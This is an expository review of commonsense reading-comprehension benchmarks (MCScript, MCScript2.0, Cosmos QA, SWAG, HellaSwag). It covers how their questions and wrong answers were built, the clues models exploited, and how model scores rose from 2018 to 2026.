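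A program that knows the scripts could legitimately answer some MCScript questions without the story, like the one about where people washed their hair. But script knowledge is of little use without the question. Someone who sees only "a shovel" and "bare hands" cannot tell which is right, but should do much better after learning that the question is about digging a hole. The network gained only 1.3 points from seeing the question, so it was probably relying mostly on which answers tend to be right in this dataset, and much less on knowledge of the situations.

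### Hiding sentences and filtering answers

In the MCScript2.0 paper, Ostermann and colleagues accepted that their first dataset did not require commonsense knowledge. They examined 50 development questions that a MITRE-style classifier had got wrong, to see whether these harder questions needed script knowledge. For more than 90 percent of them, script knowledge was only marginally relevant. One was whether it would have been easier to plant the tree with help. The obvious answer is yes, because help generally makes work easier, which has little to do with the script for planting trees.

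Writers who saw the story had asked questions that the text answered, while writers who didn't see it had asked questions with stock answers. MCScript2.0 showed writers the story and later removed the part they had asked about. It reused the 2,119 MCScript stories and added 1,800 on 90 new scenarios. To choose what writers would ask about, the researchers considered every fourth sentence of a story and kept those with fewer than 20 words and at least two noun phrases, which gave about two target sentences per story.

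When the researchers highlighted a target sentence and asked workers for questions about it, many of the questions were again too general or made no sense. They therefore had a parser pick out the noun phrases and verb phrases in each target sentence. One set of workers wrote a question about each noun phrase, which usually names a participant in the script. Another set wrote a question about time for each verb phrase, which usually names an event. The researchers did not accept questions that began with an auxiliary verb such as "did", which ruled out yes/no questions.

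They then deleted the target sentences and collected five new judgments per question on the shortened stories, using the same labels as before. One story about baking a cake lost the sentence about putting it in the oven. The question is when the baker put the pan in the oven, and the options are "after mixing the batter" and "after eating the cake". A reader has to know the order of events to choose. In another story, a host counts out spoons, forks and knives for 14 guests, and the reader must decide whether the host brought them to the table after counting them or after placing them on the table.

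Deleting a sentence does not always remove its information from the story. Guests who appear in a deleted sentence probably appear elsewhere, while a story usually mentions an event such as carrying the cutlery only once. As a result, more than 60 percent of "when" questions were script-based, compared with less than half of "what" questions. Four student assistants deleted duplicates and nonsense and replaced several thousand bad answers, which left 19,821 questions on 3,487 stories. Half of the questions were script-based, 40 percent were text-based, and the workers were split between the two labels on the remaining 10 percent.

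The other change was in how the researchers selected wrong answers. Workers wrote three to five for each question, and instead of the most common one, the researchers chose the one that was hardest for a classifier to tell from a right answer. They adapted this method, called adversarial filtering, from SWAG, a 2018 commonsense dataset, and used the logistic regression model from MITRE's system as the classifier.

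1. Choose one wrong answer at random for every question.
2. Set aside all the questions on a batch of 250 stories. Train the classifier on the rest, using the wrong answers chosen so far.
3. For each question in the batch, have the classifier estimate how likely every one of its wrong answers is to be right. Choose the wrong answer with the highest estimate.
4. Do the same with the next batch until every question has had its turn.
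5. Go through the whole dataset again, and stop once a pass changes no more than 50 choices.

Suppose workers had written three wrong answers to the question about the cake: "after eating the cake", "at the gym" and "next year". The classifier might give these estimates of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. The first is highest because the story mentions eating and the answer's words resemble those of right answers elsewhere. The procedure would keep "after eating the cake". A person rejects this answer immediately, but a program cannot do so by matching words.

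The researchers worked in batches so that the classifier never scored answers it was trained on. They repeated the process because replacing wrong answers changes the training data, and so the patterns the classifier can find. But the classifier's accuracy dropped close to chance after a single pass, whatever batch size they tried.

Five student assistants each answered the MCScript2.0 questions on 60 stories and averaged 97.4 percent. This was less than a point below the human score on MCScript, so the filtering had not selected many wrong answers that people find defensible.

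### The same programs on both tests

The MCScript2.0 paper compares three programs on the two datasets: the logistic regression classifier, the attentive reader and TriAN with its ConceptNet links. It uses a single TriAN network without training on RACE, so TriAN's score on MCScript is lower than its contest score.

| Test-taker | MCScript, script-based | MCScript, text-based | MCScript, all | MCScript2.0, script-based | MCScript2.0, text-based | MCScript2.0, all |
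|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76% | 81% | 79% | 56% | 67% | 61% |
| Attentive reader | 75% | 71% | 72% | 63% | 68% | 65% |
| TriAN | 79% | 81% | 80% | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| People | | | 98% | | | 97% |

Script-based questions are now harder than text-based ones for all three programs, as expected if the label is accurate. TriAN's score dropped by 12 points on script-based questions and by only three on text-based ones. Its 67 percent on script-based questions becomes 34 percent after correcting for guessing, so ConceptNet's links between words evidently did not supply what these questions require. The logistic classifier's score dropped the most, but the questions had been filtered against it, so its low score was expected and is weak evidence about their difficulty.

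The changes in the programs' scores on particular question words fit the stock-answer explanation. On "who" questions, where the narrator had so often been the right answer, the attentive reader's score fell from 84 to 66 percent. It also fell from 71 to 58 percent on "when" questions and from 73 to 62 percent on "where" questions. On "what" questions it rose from 66 to 70 percent, possibly because the noun phrases they ask about tend to recur in the rest of the story. "When" questions were the hardest type for all three programs on MCScript2.0, and the logistic classifier got 55 percent on them. Many of TriAN's errors concerned the usual order of events, such as whether people put the nozzle in the tank before or after filling up with gas.

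The programs did equally well on old and new scenarios, so the new scenarios did not explain the drop. That left the new way of collecting questions and the new way of choosing answers, called adversarial filtering. To separate the two, Ostermann and colleagues made a second version of MCScript2.0 with the same stories and questions but with answers chosen by MCScript's rules. They found that adversarial filtering accounted for about two thirds of TriAN's drop from 80 to 72 percent, or roughly five points, and the new questions for the other third, roughly three points.

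The five points reflect the choice of both right and wrong answers, because the two datasets also chose their right answers differently. MCScript's rules took the one with the least overlap with the story, whereas MCScript2.0 uses the most common one. Yes/no questions made up 29 percent of MCScript and were among the hardest for every program, partly because "yes" and "no" have no content to compare with a story. Excluding them should have raised scores, so the hidden sentences may have made the test harder by more than three points.

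Most of the increase in difficulty came from the answers, although the researchers had redesigned the questions to require scripts. TriAN's score changed by about five points even when the stories and questions stayed the same. A score of 80 percent on MCScript therefore depends heavily on which wrong answers the program has to reject. It cannot mean that the program has the scripts for 80 percent of the situations, or for 60 percent after correcting for guessing.

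Filtering removes the clues that one particular classifier can use, but a stronger program may find others. Ostermann and colleagues did not report how well a program does on MCScript2.0 when it sees only the options, or only the question and options. Without those baselines, readers cannot tell how much of a later system's score required reading the story.

### Pretrained models

Much stronger programs followed almost at once. BERT, released by Google in 2018, and XLNet, from 2019, are language models that train on general text before they see any test questions. Developers then fine-tune them by continuing the training on questions from a particular test. *Incorporating Relation Knowledge into Commonsense Reading Comprehension with Multi-task Learning* (2019) reports that the smaller version of BERT scored 87.53 percent on MCScript after fine-tuning, about three and a half points more than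 the contest winner a year earlier. Additional training on relations between words raised the score by another 0.7 points.

MCScript2.0 was the basis of a contest at COIN, a workshop on commonsense inference held in Hong Kong in November 2019. Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)*, reported on five entries, all of which used pretrained models.

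| Team | Pretrained model | Added knowledge base | All questions | Script-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSH-SJTU | XLNet | None | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| IIT-KGP | BERT and XLNet | None | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| BLCU-NLP | BERT | None | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| JDA | BERT | ConceptNet, ATOMIC, WebChild | 80.7% | 77.5% |
| KARNA | BERT | ConceptNet | 73.3% | 69.7% |

The difference between the top two systems is not statistically significant. Both used XLNet, and *IIT-KGP at COIN* (Sharma and Roychowdhury, 2019) combined it with BERT by averaging the two models' outputs. Correcting for guessing lowers the winner's score from 90.6 to 81 percent and the human score from 97.4 to 95 percent.

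The organizers had kept all the stories on five scenarios out of the training data. The two leading systems scored 91.5 and 93.1 percent on these, slightly better than on the test as a whole, so memorized answers for particular scenarios cannot explain their success. Five scenarios is a small sample, and these may have been easy for a pretrained model, but the three older programs had all done worse on them than on the rest. The best system still got many questions about the usual order of events wrong.

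The two teams that used knowledge bases came last, but both found that removing the knowledge base made their own system worse. The ranking doesn't show that knowledge bases do harm, because the systems differed in many other ways. Of the three knowledge bases that JDA tried, ConceptNet helped most. This may be because ConceptNet includes material from the same collection of everyday stories that supplied some of the test's scenarios, as the organizers pointed out. Jeff Da, who entered JDA, also reported with Kasai in *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code* (2019) that adding information from a knowledge graph to BERT improved its accuracy on MCScript2.0.

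The winning team ran a more direct test, though on the workshop's other contest, which used news articles. In *Pingan Smart Health and SJTU at COIN*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) added WordNet, a database of word meanings, to BERT and XLNet. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 69.8 to 71.1 percent for BERT and fell from 80.6 to 80.3 percent for XLNet. The team ran each experiment only once, so differences this small may be noise. Together with those on MCScript and MCScript2.0, these results suggest that a knowledge base adds about a point to a weaker model's score and little or nothing to a stronger one's. Replacing BERT with XLNet, without WordNet, added more than ten points.

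Li and colleagues found that training XLNet on other tests before fine-tuning it on MCScript2.0 could improve its results. The model scored 91.09 percent on the development set after fine-tuning on MCScript2.0 alone, and 92.46 percent when it trained on RACE first. Training on SWAG first lowered the score to 89.36 percent, but training on RACE and then SWAG gave the best result, 92.76 percent. The team submitted a less thoroughly trained version because there was a queue on the contest's server.

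This kind of improvement is hard to interpret. RACE is a set of exam questions for students of English and was not designed to teach scripts. Training on it may have made XLNet better at reading, or at answering multiple-choice questions, without adding to its knowledge of restaurants and gas stations. A training set of 14,191 questions is also small for a model of this size, and Li and colleagues saw XLNet overfit it quickly, meaning it began to learn peculiarities of those questions.

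Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Commonsense Inference*, tried to prevent overfitting directly. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, they made small changes to the numbers that represent each word, chosen to disrupt the model's predictions as much as possible. A model trained to answer correctly despite these changes is less likely to rely on accidental details. This training method is unrelated to adversarial filtering, which is a way of choosing questions. Without a knowledge base or extra questions, adversarial training raised accuracy on the test set from 88.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.5 percent, and reached 91.6 percent on script-based questions.

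That seems to be the highest published score on MCScript2.0, and it is about five points from the human baseline. Nobody appears to have published a score for a current large language model on either dataset. *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* (Krause and Stolzenburg, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Gemma and Llama 3 on 11 commonsense datasets, but not on MCScript or MCScript2.0. The most similar of the 11 is the Story Cloze Test, where Llama 3 answered all 30 sampled questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would get 30 out of 30 about 4 percent of the time, so the sample is too small to show how close to perfect Llama 3 was.

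A current model would very probably beat the 2020 score, because models have improved so much since then. Its score would be easier to trust on MCScript2.0's test questions than on the rest of the dataset. According to COIN's *Shared Task 1*, the contest's web page, the organizers released the training and development questions with their answers but would not publish the test data. Today's models may well have been trained on the released questions.

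## Cosmos QA and inferences from personal stories, 2019 onwards

Paid workers wrote simple stories for MCScript, and 27.4 percent of its questions could not be answered from the text. In *COSMOS QA*, Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) instead used blog posts that people had written for their own reasons, and paid workers to write questions about things the posts left out. The dataset has 35,588 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 21,886 short passages. The questions cover much more than scripts, asking why something happened, what it might lead to, what is probably true of the people involved, and what would have happened otherwise.

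### Questions about other people's blogs

The passages come from a collection of more than 1.6 million blog entries about everyday personal events that Andrew Gordon and Reid Swanson put together in 2009. Huang and colleagues used BERT to estimate how well each sentence followed from the one before, used those estimates to cut each entry into passages of 30 to 150 words, and took one passage at random from each entry. The average passage is about a third as long as an MCScript story. It is also much less explicit, because bloggers don't explain ordinary life as if to a child.

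Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote up to two questions per passage, and for each question up to two right answers and three wrong ones. The instructions suggested questions about causes, effects, facts about people or things, and counterfactuals. Workers were also told to avoid the passage's words in right answers, to use as many of them as possible in wrong answers, and to keep all the answers similar in length and style.

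One passage is by somebody who needs another person to dress them every morning, tie their shoes and put up their hair. Every menial task takes "an unprecedented amount of effort". The writer adds that they are not dying, and that friends are visiting from Jersey. The question asks for a possible reason why the writer needed someone to dress them, and the options are that the writer

- doesn't like putting effort into these tasks,
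- has a physical disability,
- is bad at doing their own hair,

or "None of the above choices".

The passage never mentions a disability. A reader has to know that adults normally dress themselves, and infer that somebody who needs help is either unwilling or unable. The effort and the remark about not dying both point to a physical problem. Being bad at hair would not explain the shoes. Both distractors borrow words from the passage ("effort", "tasks", "hair"), in line with the instructions, while the right answer shares no content words with it. The right answer is only the best of the options, though, because "unprecedented" suggests a recent problem, and many readers would probably have thought of an injury first.

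Huang and colleagues sorted 500 questions by hand and judged that 93.8 percent of them needed commonsense knowledge.

| What the question asks about | Share of the 500 questions |
|---|---|
| Causes or results of an event | 27.2% |
| Facts that the situation implies | 23.8% |
| Somebody's motives | 16.0% |
| How a person or thing would react | 13.2% |
| What happens before or after | 12.4% |
| What would have happened otherwise | 4.4% |
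| Something else, such as a cultural norm | 12.6% |
| No commonsense needed | 6.2% |

The commonsense types add up to more than 93.8 percent, so some questions must have counted under more than one type. The row on what happens before or after is the closest to script knowledge, and it covers about one question in eight. The comparison with MCScript's 27.4 percent is also indirect, because MCScript's workers decided whether they could find the answer in the story, while for Cosmos QA the researchers classified questions they had commissioned for the purpose.

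### Two uses for "None of the above"

Three other workers checked each question. They judged whether the passage and question made sense, picked an answer, and said whether the question required commonsense knowledge and whether they could have answered it without the passage. Huang and colleagues accepted a question if all three workers found it satisfactory and at least two picked the intended answer, which left 33,219 questions. Unlike the Story Cloze Test, Cosmos QA kept questions even when one of the three workers picked a different answer, so some ambiguous questions were bound to get through.

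For another 2,369 questions, at least two workers picked the intended answer, but at least one thought the question could be answered without the passage or without commonsense. Huang and colleagues kept these questions but replaced the right answer with "None of the above", which became the new right answer. These questions bring the total to 35,588.

If the phrase had appeared only in those questions, a model could have answered them correctly by picking it whenever it appeared. Huang and colleagues therefore also put it into 70 percent of the accepted questions, chosen at random, in place of the weakest distractor. To find that distractor, they fine-tuned three versions of BERT to estimate how naturally an answer followed the passage, the question, or both together, and chose the distractor with the lowest total.

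This fix left a different clue. By these figures, "None of the above" is an option in about 25,600 questions and the right answer in only 9 percent of them. A model that has learned never to choose it can guess among three options in most questions instead of four. In the test set, where it is the right answer 8.4 percent of the time, such a guesser would get

$$0.916 \times \left(0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 28\%$$

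of the questions right, assuming that the 70 percent applies evenly. The usual chance level of 25 percent is therefore about three points too low for a model that has seen the training data.

### How much BERT could do without the story

Huang and colleagues took their 7,000 test questions and 3,000 development questions from the workers who had written the best questions, and left the other 25,588 for training. To measure human performance, they had three workers answer 200 test questions and took the majority answer, which was right 94.0 percent of the time.

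| Test-taker | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching against the passage | 24.9% | 0% |
| TriAN | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 54.4% | 39.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| BERT with extra attention layers | 68.4% | 57.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 92.0% |

The correction is the same as before, but with four options. A program that matched words did no better than guessing, which suggests that the instructions to writers worked. TriAN, which had ranked first in the MCScript contest, did poorly. Huang and colleagues' own system, the best of the nine, added layers to BERT that compare the passage, the question and the answer with each other. It scored 1.3 points higher than plain BERT. More data would probably not have helped BERT much, since its accuracy hardly rose after the first 15,000 training questions.

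Training on other tests did little to improve BERT's score on Cosmos QA. BERT answered 42.5 percent of the questions correctly when trained only on RACE, a set of reading examinations, and 28.5 percent when trained only on SWAG. Training on one or both of these first and then on Cosmos QA gave between 68.2 and 68.9 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for training on Cosmos QA alone.

Huang and colleagues then ran partial-input baselines.

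| What fine-tuned BERT saw | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Passage and options | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| Question and options | 55.9% | 41.2% |
| Options only | 40.3% | 20.4% |

Hiding the question lowered the model's score by only 2.6 points. Huang and colleagues explained that the questions are not very diverse, so a model that sees a passage and four possible consequences can often guess that the question was what happened next. Often it doesn't need to guess the question, because the wrong options don't fit the passage whatever the question is. The small drop is therefore weak evidence of a flaw, but it shows that the model mostly chose the option that best fit the passage.

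Hiding the passage lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, but it still kept nearly three quarters of its corrected score. MITRE's network had kept about two thirds on MCScript. These figures come from different models, but they are no evidence that Cosmos QA depended more on its stories than MCScript did. BERT scored higher without the passage than GPT and TriAN did with it. Huang and colleagues had already converted the questions that any of the three checkers thought answerable without the passage. The checkers were evidently poor judges of which questions needed it, perhaps because they considered whether they could be sure of the answer, while a model gets credit for a good guess.

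Some of those guesses use commonsense knowledge. For example, the question alone implies that somebody needed help getting dressed, and a disability is a more likely reason than bad hair. Adding the question to the options raised accuracy by 15.6 points, far more than on MCScript, so the model was at least connecting questions with answers.

The 40.3 percent from the options alone is harder to defend. About three points of the gap between it and 25 percent could come from never choosing "None of the above". Two Cosmos QA questions in Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench*, which displays the answers of 25 models, suggest another source: three options share one idea, and the fourth is the answer that fits. In one question, a character called Jayfry waits in the cold behind a tree. Three options say that he likes the weather, that it rejuvenates him, and that he enjoys being outside, while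 the fourth says he is waiting for someone. The other question is about why other groups must have joined a march. Three options say they joined to confirm its messages, to enforce them, or out of solidarity with them, while the fourth says they joined with different messages. About four in five models got each question right. Two questions cannot show how common the pattern is, but it could easily arise, since a worker who has to invent three wrong answers may well write one idea three times. The passage about Jayfry, who wears robes and is waiting for a column to pass him, also reads like fiction, so not all the blog entries were personal stories.

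### Wrong answers that make sense

Huang and colleagues examined 100 development questions that their best system got wrong. They attributed 30 of the errors to passages that required connecting several sentences. In one, a suicidal patient walks out of a hospital unit unnoticed and takes the elevator to the top floor. Asked what would have happened if the staff had done their job properly, the system answered that she would have reached the elevator faster with help. This answer would be sensible without the passage, because hospital staff help patients get around.

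Another 19 errors involved several steps of inference. In one, a blogger chats with friends until morning, forgets to sleep and wakes up with a headache. To say what would have happened without the chat, a model has to work out that the chat caused the headache and then remove the cause. The system answered that she would have been lonely and stayed up all night.

The largest group was 33 answers that conflicted with human common sense. In Huang and colleagues' example, a mother who has no family or friends to help with childcare finds a daycare center, and the question is what would have happened if she couldn't find one. The marked answer is that she would try to find a babysitter, and the system chose that she would leave the baby alone at home. Huang and colleagues conceded that both could be correct, but argued that people know it is unsafe to leave a baby alone. That is a reason why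 she shouldn't do it, but the question was what would happen. A third option, taking the baby to work, is also defensible, though she is a nurse. The marked answer is the most likely, but picking another does not necessarily show a lack of knowledge. Because only two of three checkers had to agree, the dataset probably contains many questions like this, and they may account for some of the six points that people lost.

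"None of the above" was the right answer for 14 of the 100 errors but for only 8.7 percent of development questions, so the system must have missed roughly half the questions with that answer and about 30 percent of the rest. The estimate is rough because it rests on 14 cases. To choose that answer correctly, a model has to judge that every other option is bad. A model that scores each option and picks the highest has no natural way to make that judgment.

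### Answers without options

People rarely get a list of options in real life, so Huang and colleagues also had a model write its own answers. They used the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 117 million parameters, both as released and after fine-tuning on the training passages, questions and right answers. They left out questions whose answer was "None of the above". For each of 200 test questions, three workers saw four generated answers and selected all the plausible ones. An answer counted as correct only if all three workers selected it. The untuned model's answers were correct 11 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned model's 29 percent.

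In one story the blogger clears old food out of two cupboards while a relative's parents keep dropping off boxes of food. The workers accepted the fine-tuned model's reason, that the cupboard "was no longer able to hold food". They rejected the untuned model's answer, that the blogger had never cleaned cupboards before.

It is tempting to set the 29 percent beside BERT's 67.1 percent and conclude that a model can recognize far more than it can produce. The figures don't support this, for several reasons:

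- BERT could get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. A random string of words would almost never satisfy three people.
- The written answers had to satisfy all three workers, while the multiple-choice key needed only two of three. If the three workers had judged independently, and each had accepted 66 percent of the answers, all three would have agreed on 29 percent ($0.66^3 \approx 0.29$). Their judgments were surely not independent, so the typical worker probably accepted somewhere between 29 and 66 percent.
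- The GPT-2 answers were random samples, not the model's best attempts, and GPT-2 and BERT are different models.
- Nobody put human answers through the same procedure, so there is no human baseline for the 29 percent.

The two versions of GPT-2 can be fairly compared because they were evaluated on the same test. Fine-tuning more than doubled the share of acceptable answers, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from learning to write a short, relevant reply.

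Huang and colleagues also found that more than 84 percent of the accepted answers meant the same as the marked answer, and concluded that Cosmos QA could serve as a test of written answers. However, the fine-tuned model had trained on marked answers by the same group of workers, so its answers were likely to resemble them. Even so, up to 16 percent of the answers that three people accepted differed in meaning from the marked one, and a program that compared the two would mark them wrong.

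### From 68 to 92 percent

Models improved quickly on Cosmos QA. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) lists test scores of 83.5 percent for RoBERTa, 85.4 percent for ALBERT, another successor to BERT, and 90.3 percent for T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The paper's own system, UNICORN, reached 91.8 percent. It is the same T5 model, trained on six commonsense tests together and then on Cosmos QA alone.

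No published model score on the hidden test answers appears to exceed the human baseline of 94 percent, but that baseline is uncertain. It comes from 188 correct answers to 200 questions, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 90 to 96 percent. UNICORN's 91.8 percent is inside that range. The human figure is also a majority vote of three people, which usually does better than one person would, while UNICORN's is the accuracy of one model. By early 2021, then, the test could no longer separate the best model from people, though the best model had been 25 points behind less than two years earlier.

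Lourie and colleagues also tried adding knowledge graphs, partly because reporting bias might keep commonsense knowledge out of ordinary text. They trained a smaller T5 to complete entries from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, a graph of everyday causes and effects, alongside Cosmos QA. It scored 81.8 percent on the development set with either graph or both, and 81.9 percent with neither. Training on the other five commonsense tests before Cosmos QA raised the score to 83.2 percent. As on MCScript2.0, a knowledge base did not improve a strong model. Lourie and colleagues noted that the graph entries, which are not in question form, may have been a poor match for the test.

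### From test to training material

Cosmos QA was soon used as training data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) turned 62 existing datasets, including Cosmos QA, into plain-English instructions, with ten phrasings for each dataset. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter language model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. This procedure, instruction tuning, teaches a model to do what a user asks. Cosmos QA is also in P3, a public collection of prompts used to train T0, another 2021 model.

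Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on Cosmos QA using a version that had not been trained on it or on any other dataset for reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning. That version scored 58.4 percent without worked examples, less than BERT had scored two years earlier after training on Cosmos QA. FLAN had over a hundred times as many parameters as BERT, so it is unlikely to have known less about everyday life. A good part of BERT's score probably came from learning the patterns in this dataset's questions and answers.

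Versions of FLAN that Wei and colleagues prepared for other tests did train on Cosmos QA, and the limit of 30,000 examples per dataset was high enough to include its whole training set. Later developers could use the same collections, and they do not always list what they used. A later model tested on Cosmos QA without worked examples may therefore have been, in effect, fine-tuned for it. If the test questions come from the training set, the model may also have seen the answers, a form of contamination.

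This matters because almost all recent scores use the released questions. Huang and colleagues kept the test answers secret, and Huang's (2019) web page for the dataset, *Cosmos QA*, refers anyone who wants a score to a leaderboard. The Allen Institute for AI, which ran the leaderboard, announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025 and take no new submissions. New models can therefore no longer be tested on the protected questions, at least through that route. The training and development files, which include answers, contain 28,247 questions, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalog.

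### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, added two options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", to 10,000 of those questions. Neither was ever the right answer. They gave each model five worked examples. Falcon-7B got 25.0 percent, no better than guessing among the four original options. Llama-2-7B got 65.8 percent, Mistral-7B 81.9 percent and Qwen-14B 91.5 percent. Qwen-14B's score is similar to UNICORN's, but UNICORN was tested on the hidden test set, while Qwen-14B answered public questions that it could have been trained on.

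Ye and colleagues were less interested in accuracy than in how certain each model was. They used conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the right answer at least, say, 90 percent of the time. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ questions with known answers. For each, compute $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right option.
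2. Sort these scores and take the one at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$. With 5,000 questions, this is the 4,501st smallest.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose $1 - p$ is at most $\hat{q}$.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and less to the options, the set contains the first two. A larger set means the model is more uncertain.

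On Cosmos QA, Llama-2-7B needed an average of 2.20 options to meet the 90 percent requirement by this method, and Qwen-14B needed 1.00. A model that is right more than 90 percent of the time meets the requirement with its single best guess, so here too the test no longer distinguishes the strongest models. A stricter target, such as 99 percent, would still separate them.

A model's score can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. In *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters got 36.8 percent right when it answered directly and had to match the marked answer exactly. Automatically improved prompts alone raised this to as much as 84.8 percent. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it knew just as much about everyday life at the lower score. Better prompts may have made the task clear, got the model to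 reply in the required form, or passed on hints about the dataset. Fine-tuning without better prompts gave up to 87.9 percent, and the paper's method, which combines the two, gave 92.25 percent. A version with 3 billion parameters went from 25.0 to 87.15 percent.

A correct answer also doesn't show how a model reached it. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses Cosmos QA among other datasets to evaluate the reasoning that models write before answering. It reports no Cosmos QA scores on its measures of missing steps and violations of common sense. Such measures usually compare the model's reasoning with a reference explanation, and Cosmos QA records only which option is correct.

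Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether a model's certainty changes when a question is reworded. They sampled 10,000 questions, again with the two extra options, and had a language model rephrase each one without changing its meaning. To cover the right answer 90 percent of the time, Qwen3-8B needed an average of 1.56 options with the original wording and 1.80 with the new wording. If a score reflected only what the model knows about everyday situations, a faithful paraphrase should make no difference. However, the difference is modest, and the rephrasing could have made some questions less clear.

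Xin and colleagues' own method reduced the sets to 1.25 options for both wordings. It averages over several paraphrases and replaces the model's own probabilities with the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Across their five general datasets, most of the reduction came from the classifier and little from the averaging. The classifier was trained on 40 percent of the sampled questions, with their answers, and could have learned from them that "I don't know" and the added "None of the above" are never right. That would shrink the sets without any knowledge of everyday life.

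## How multiple-choice options give answers away, 2018 to 2026

People wrote the wrong answers for the Story Cloze Test, MCScript and Cosmos QA, and left clues that models could learn. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) instead used a program to write the wrong answers and other programs to remove those that were easy to spot. BERT still nearly matched the human score within months. Models took almost four years to do the same on HellaSwag, a rebuilt version that became one of the tests developers use most to compare language models.

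### SWAG, a test written by a program

SWAG has about 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video, each made from two consecutive captions of a YouTube clip or a film. The test-taker reads the first caption and the subject of the second, then picks the ending of the second from four options. In one item, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. In the right ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In the wrong ones, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as the music plays, or is in the crowd watching the dancers.

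The right ending is the caption that came next. For the wrong ones, Zellers and colleagues trained a small language model on captions and had it write 1,023 endings per question. These endings tended to stay on topic but make little physical sense. Adversarial filtering, which MCScript2.0 later borrowed, then kept the endings that four classifiers were worst at telling from real ones. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near the chance level of 25 percent.

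Workers on Mechanical Turk checked the endings and called 80 percent of the real ones likely. They also called 33 percent of the generated ones likely, so the check was necessary. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

The best model in the 2018 paper scored 59.2 percent. On a sample of 100 questions, individual workers scored 82.8 percent, and a majority vote of five scored 88 percent. Zellers and colleagues expected some subtle clues to remain. They also asked workers to compare right endings with the wrong ones their best model had chosen. About a third of the reasons workers gave had nothing to do with the first caption, because the wrong ending was either implausible in any context or malformed, like "the man is getting out of the horse".

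BERT came out a few months later and scored 86.7 percent after fine-tuning, better than a single worker. In November 2018, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues were already asking in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* whether such gains were real progress. They examined SWAG and the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small set of pronoun puzzles, and pointed to regularities in the questions and differences in their difficulty.

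Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, tested what BERT had learned by hiding parts of the questions.

| What fine-tuned BERT saw | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| First caption and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each ending in random order | 60.4% |

BERT, given scrambled endings and no context, scored slightly higher than the best model in the 2018 paper had scored on intact questions. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly learned the dataset's stylistic patterns during fine-tuning. That seems right for most of the score, but perhaps not all. BERT beat the earlier model after training on only 64 questions, which is very few for learning a dataset's style, so its earlier training on general text must have helped too.

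### HellaSwag

To find where the clues came from, Zellers and colleagues ran the filtering again with BERT as the classifier. On endings written by SWAG's small language model, BERT's accuracy stayed above about 75 percent however long the filter ran. On endings written by GPT, OpenAI's 2018 model, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The small model's writing was so different from human writing that filtering could not hide the difference.

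HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It kept one of SWAG's two sources of video captions and added WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Of its 70,000 questions, 45,000 come from WikiHow. In these, the test-taker reads up to three sentences of an article and picks the passage that follows. In a question about driving, one wrong option is to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

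BERT's accuracy after filtering rose with the length of the WikiHow endings, from about 35 percent with one sentence to 40 percent with two and 50 percent with three, because a longer text gives a classifier more clues. It also gives people more chances to notice a mistake. Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings, which people found easy.

After filtering, people got only 60 percent of the short video caption questions right, because many of the endings that fooled BERT were sensible. Several rounds of replacing the endings that workers found realistic raised human accuracy to 94 percent. Without those replacements, the test would have counted many sensible endings as wrong.

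| Test-taker | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the 2018 SWAG paper | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| People (majority of five) | 88% | 95.6% |

Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the computing time behind earlier models and estimated that, unless algorithms or hardware improved, reaching the human score would take a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, on a fast graphics processor of the day. Both improved quickly. By 2021 GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT, got 77.2 percent with no fine-tuning. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4 when given ten worked examples, and from then on HellaSwag could no longer separate the best models from people.

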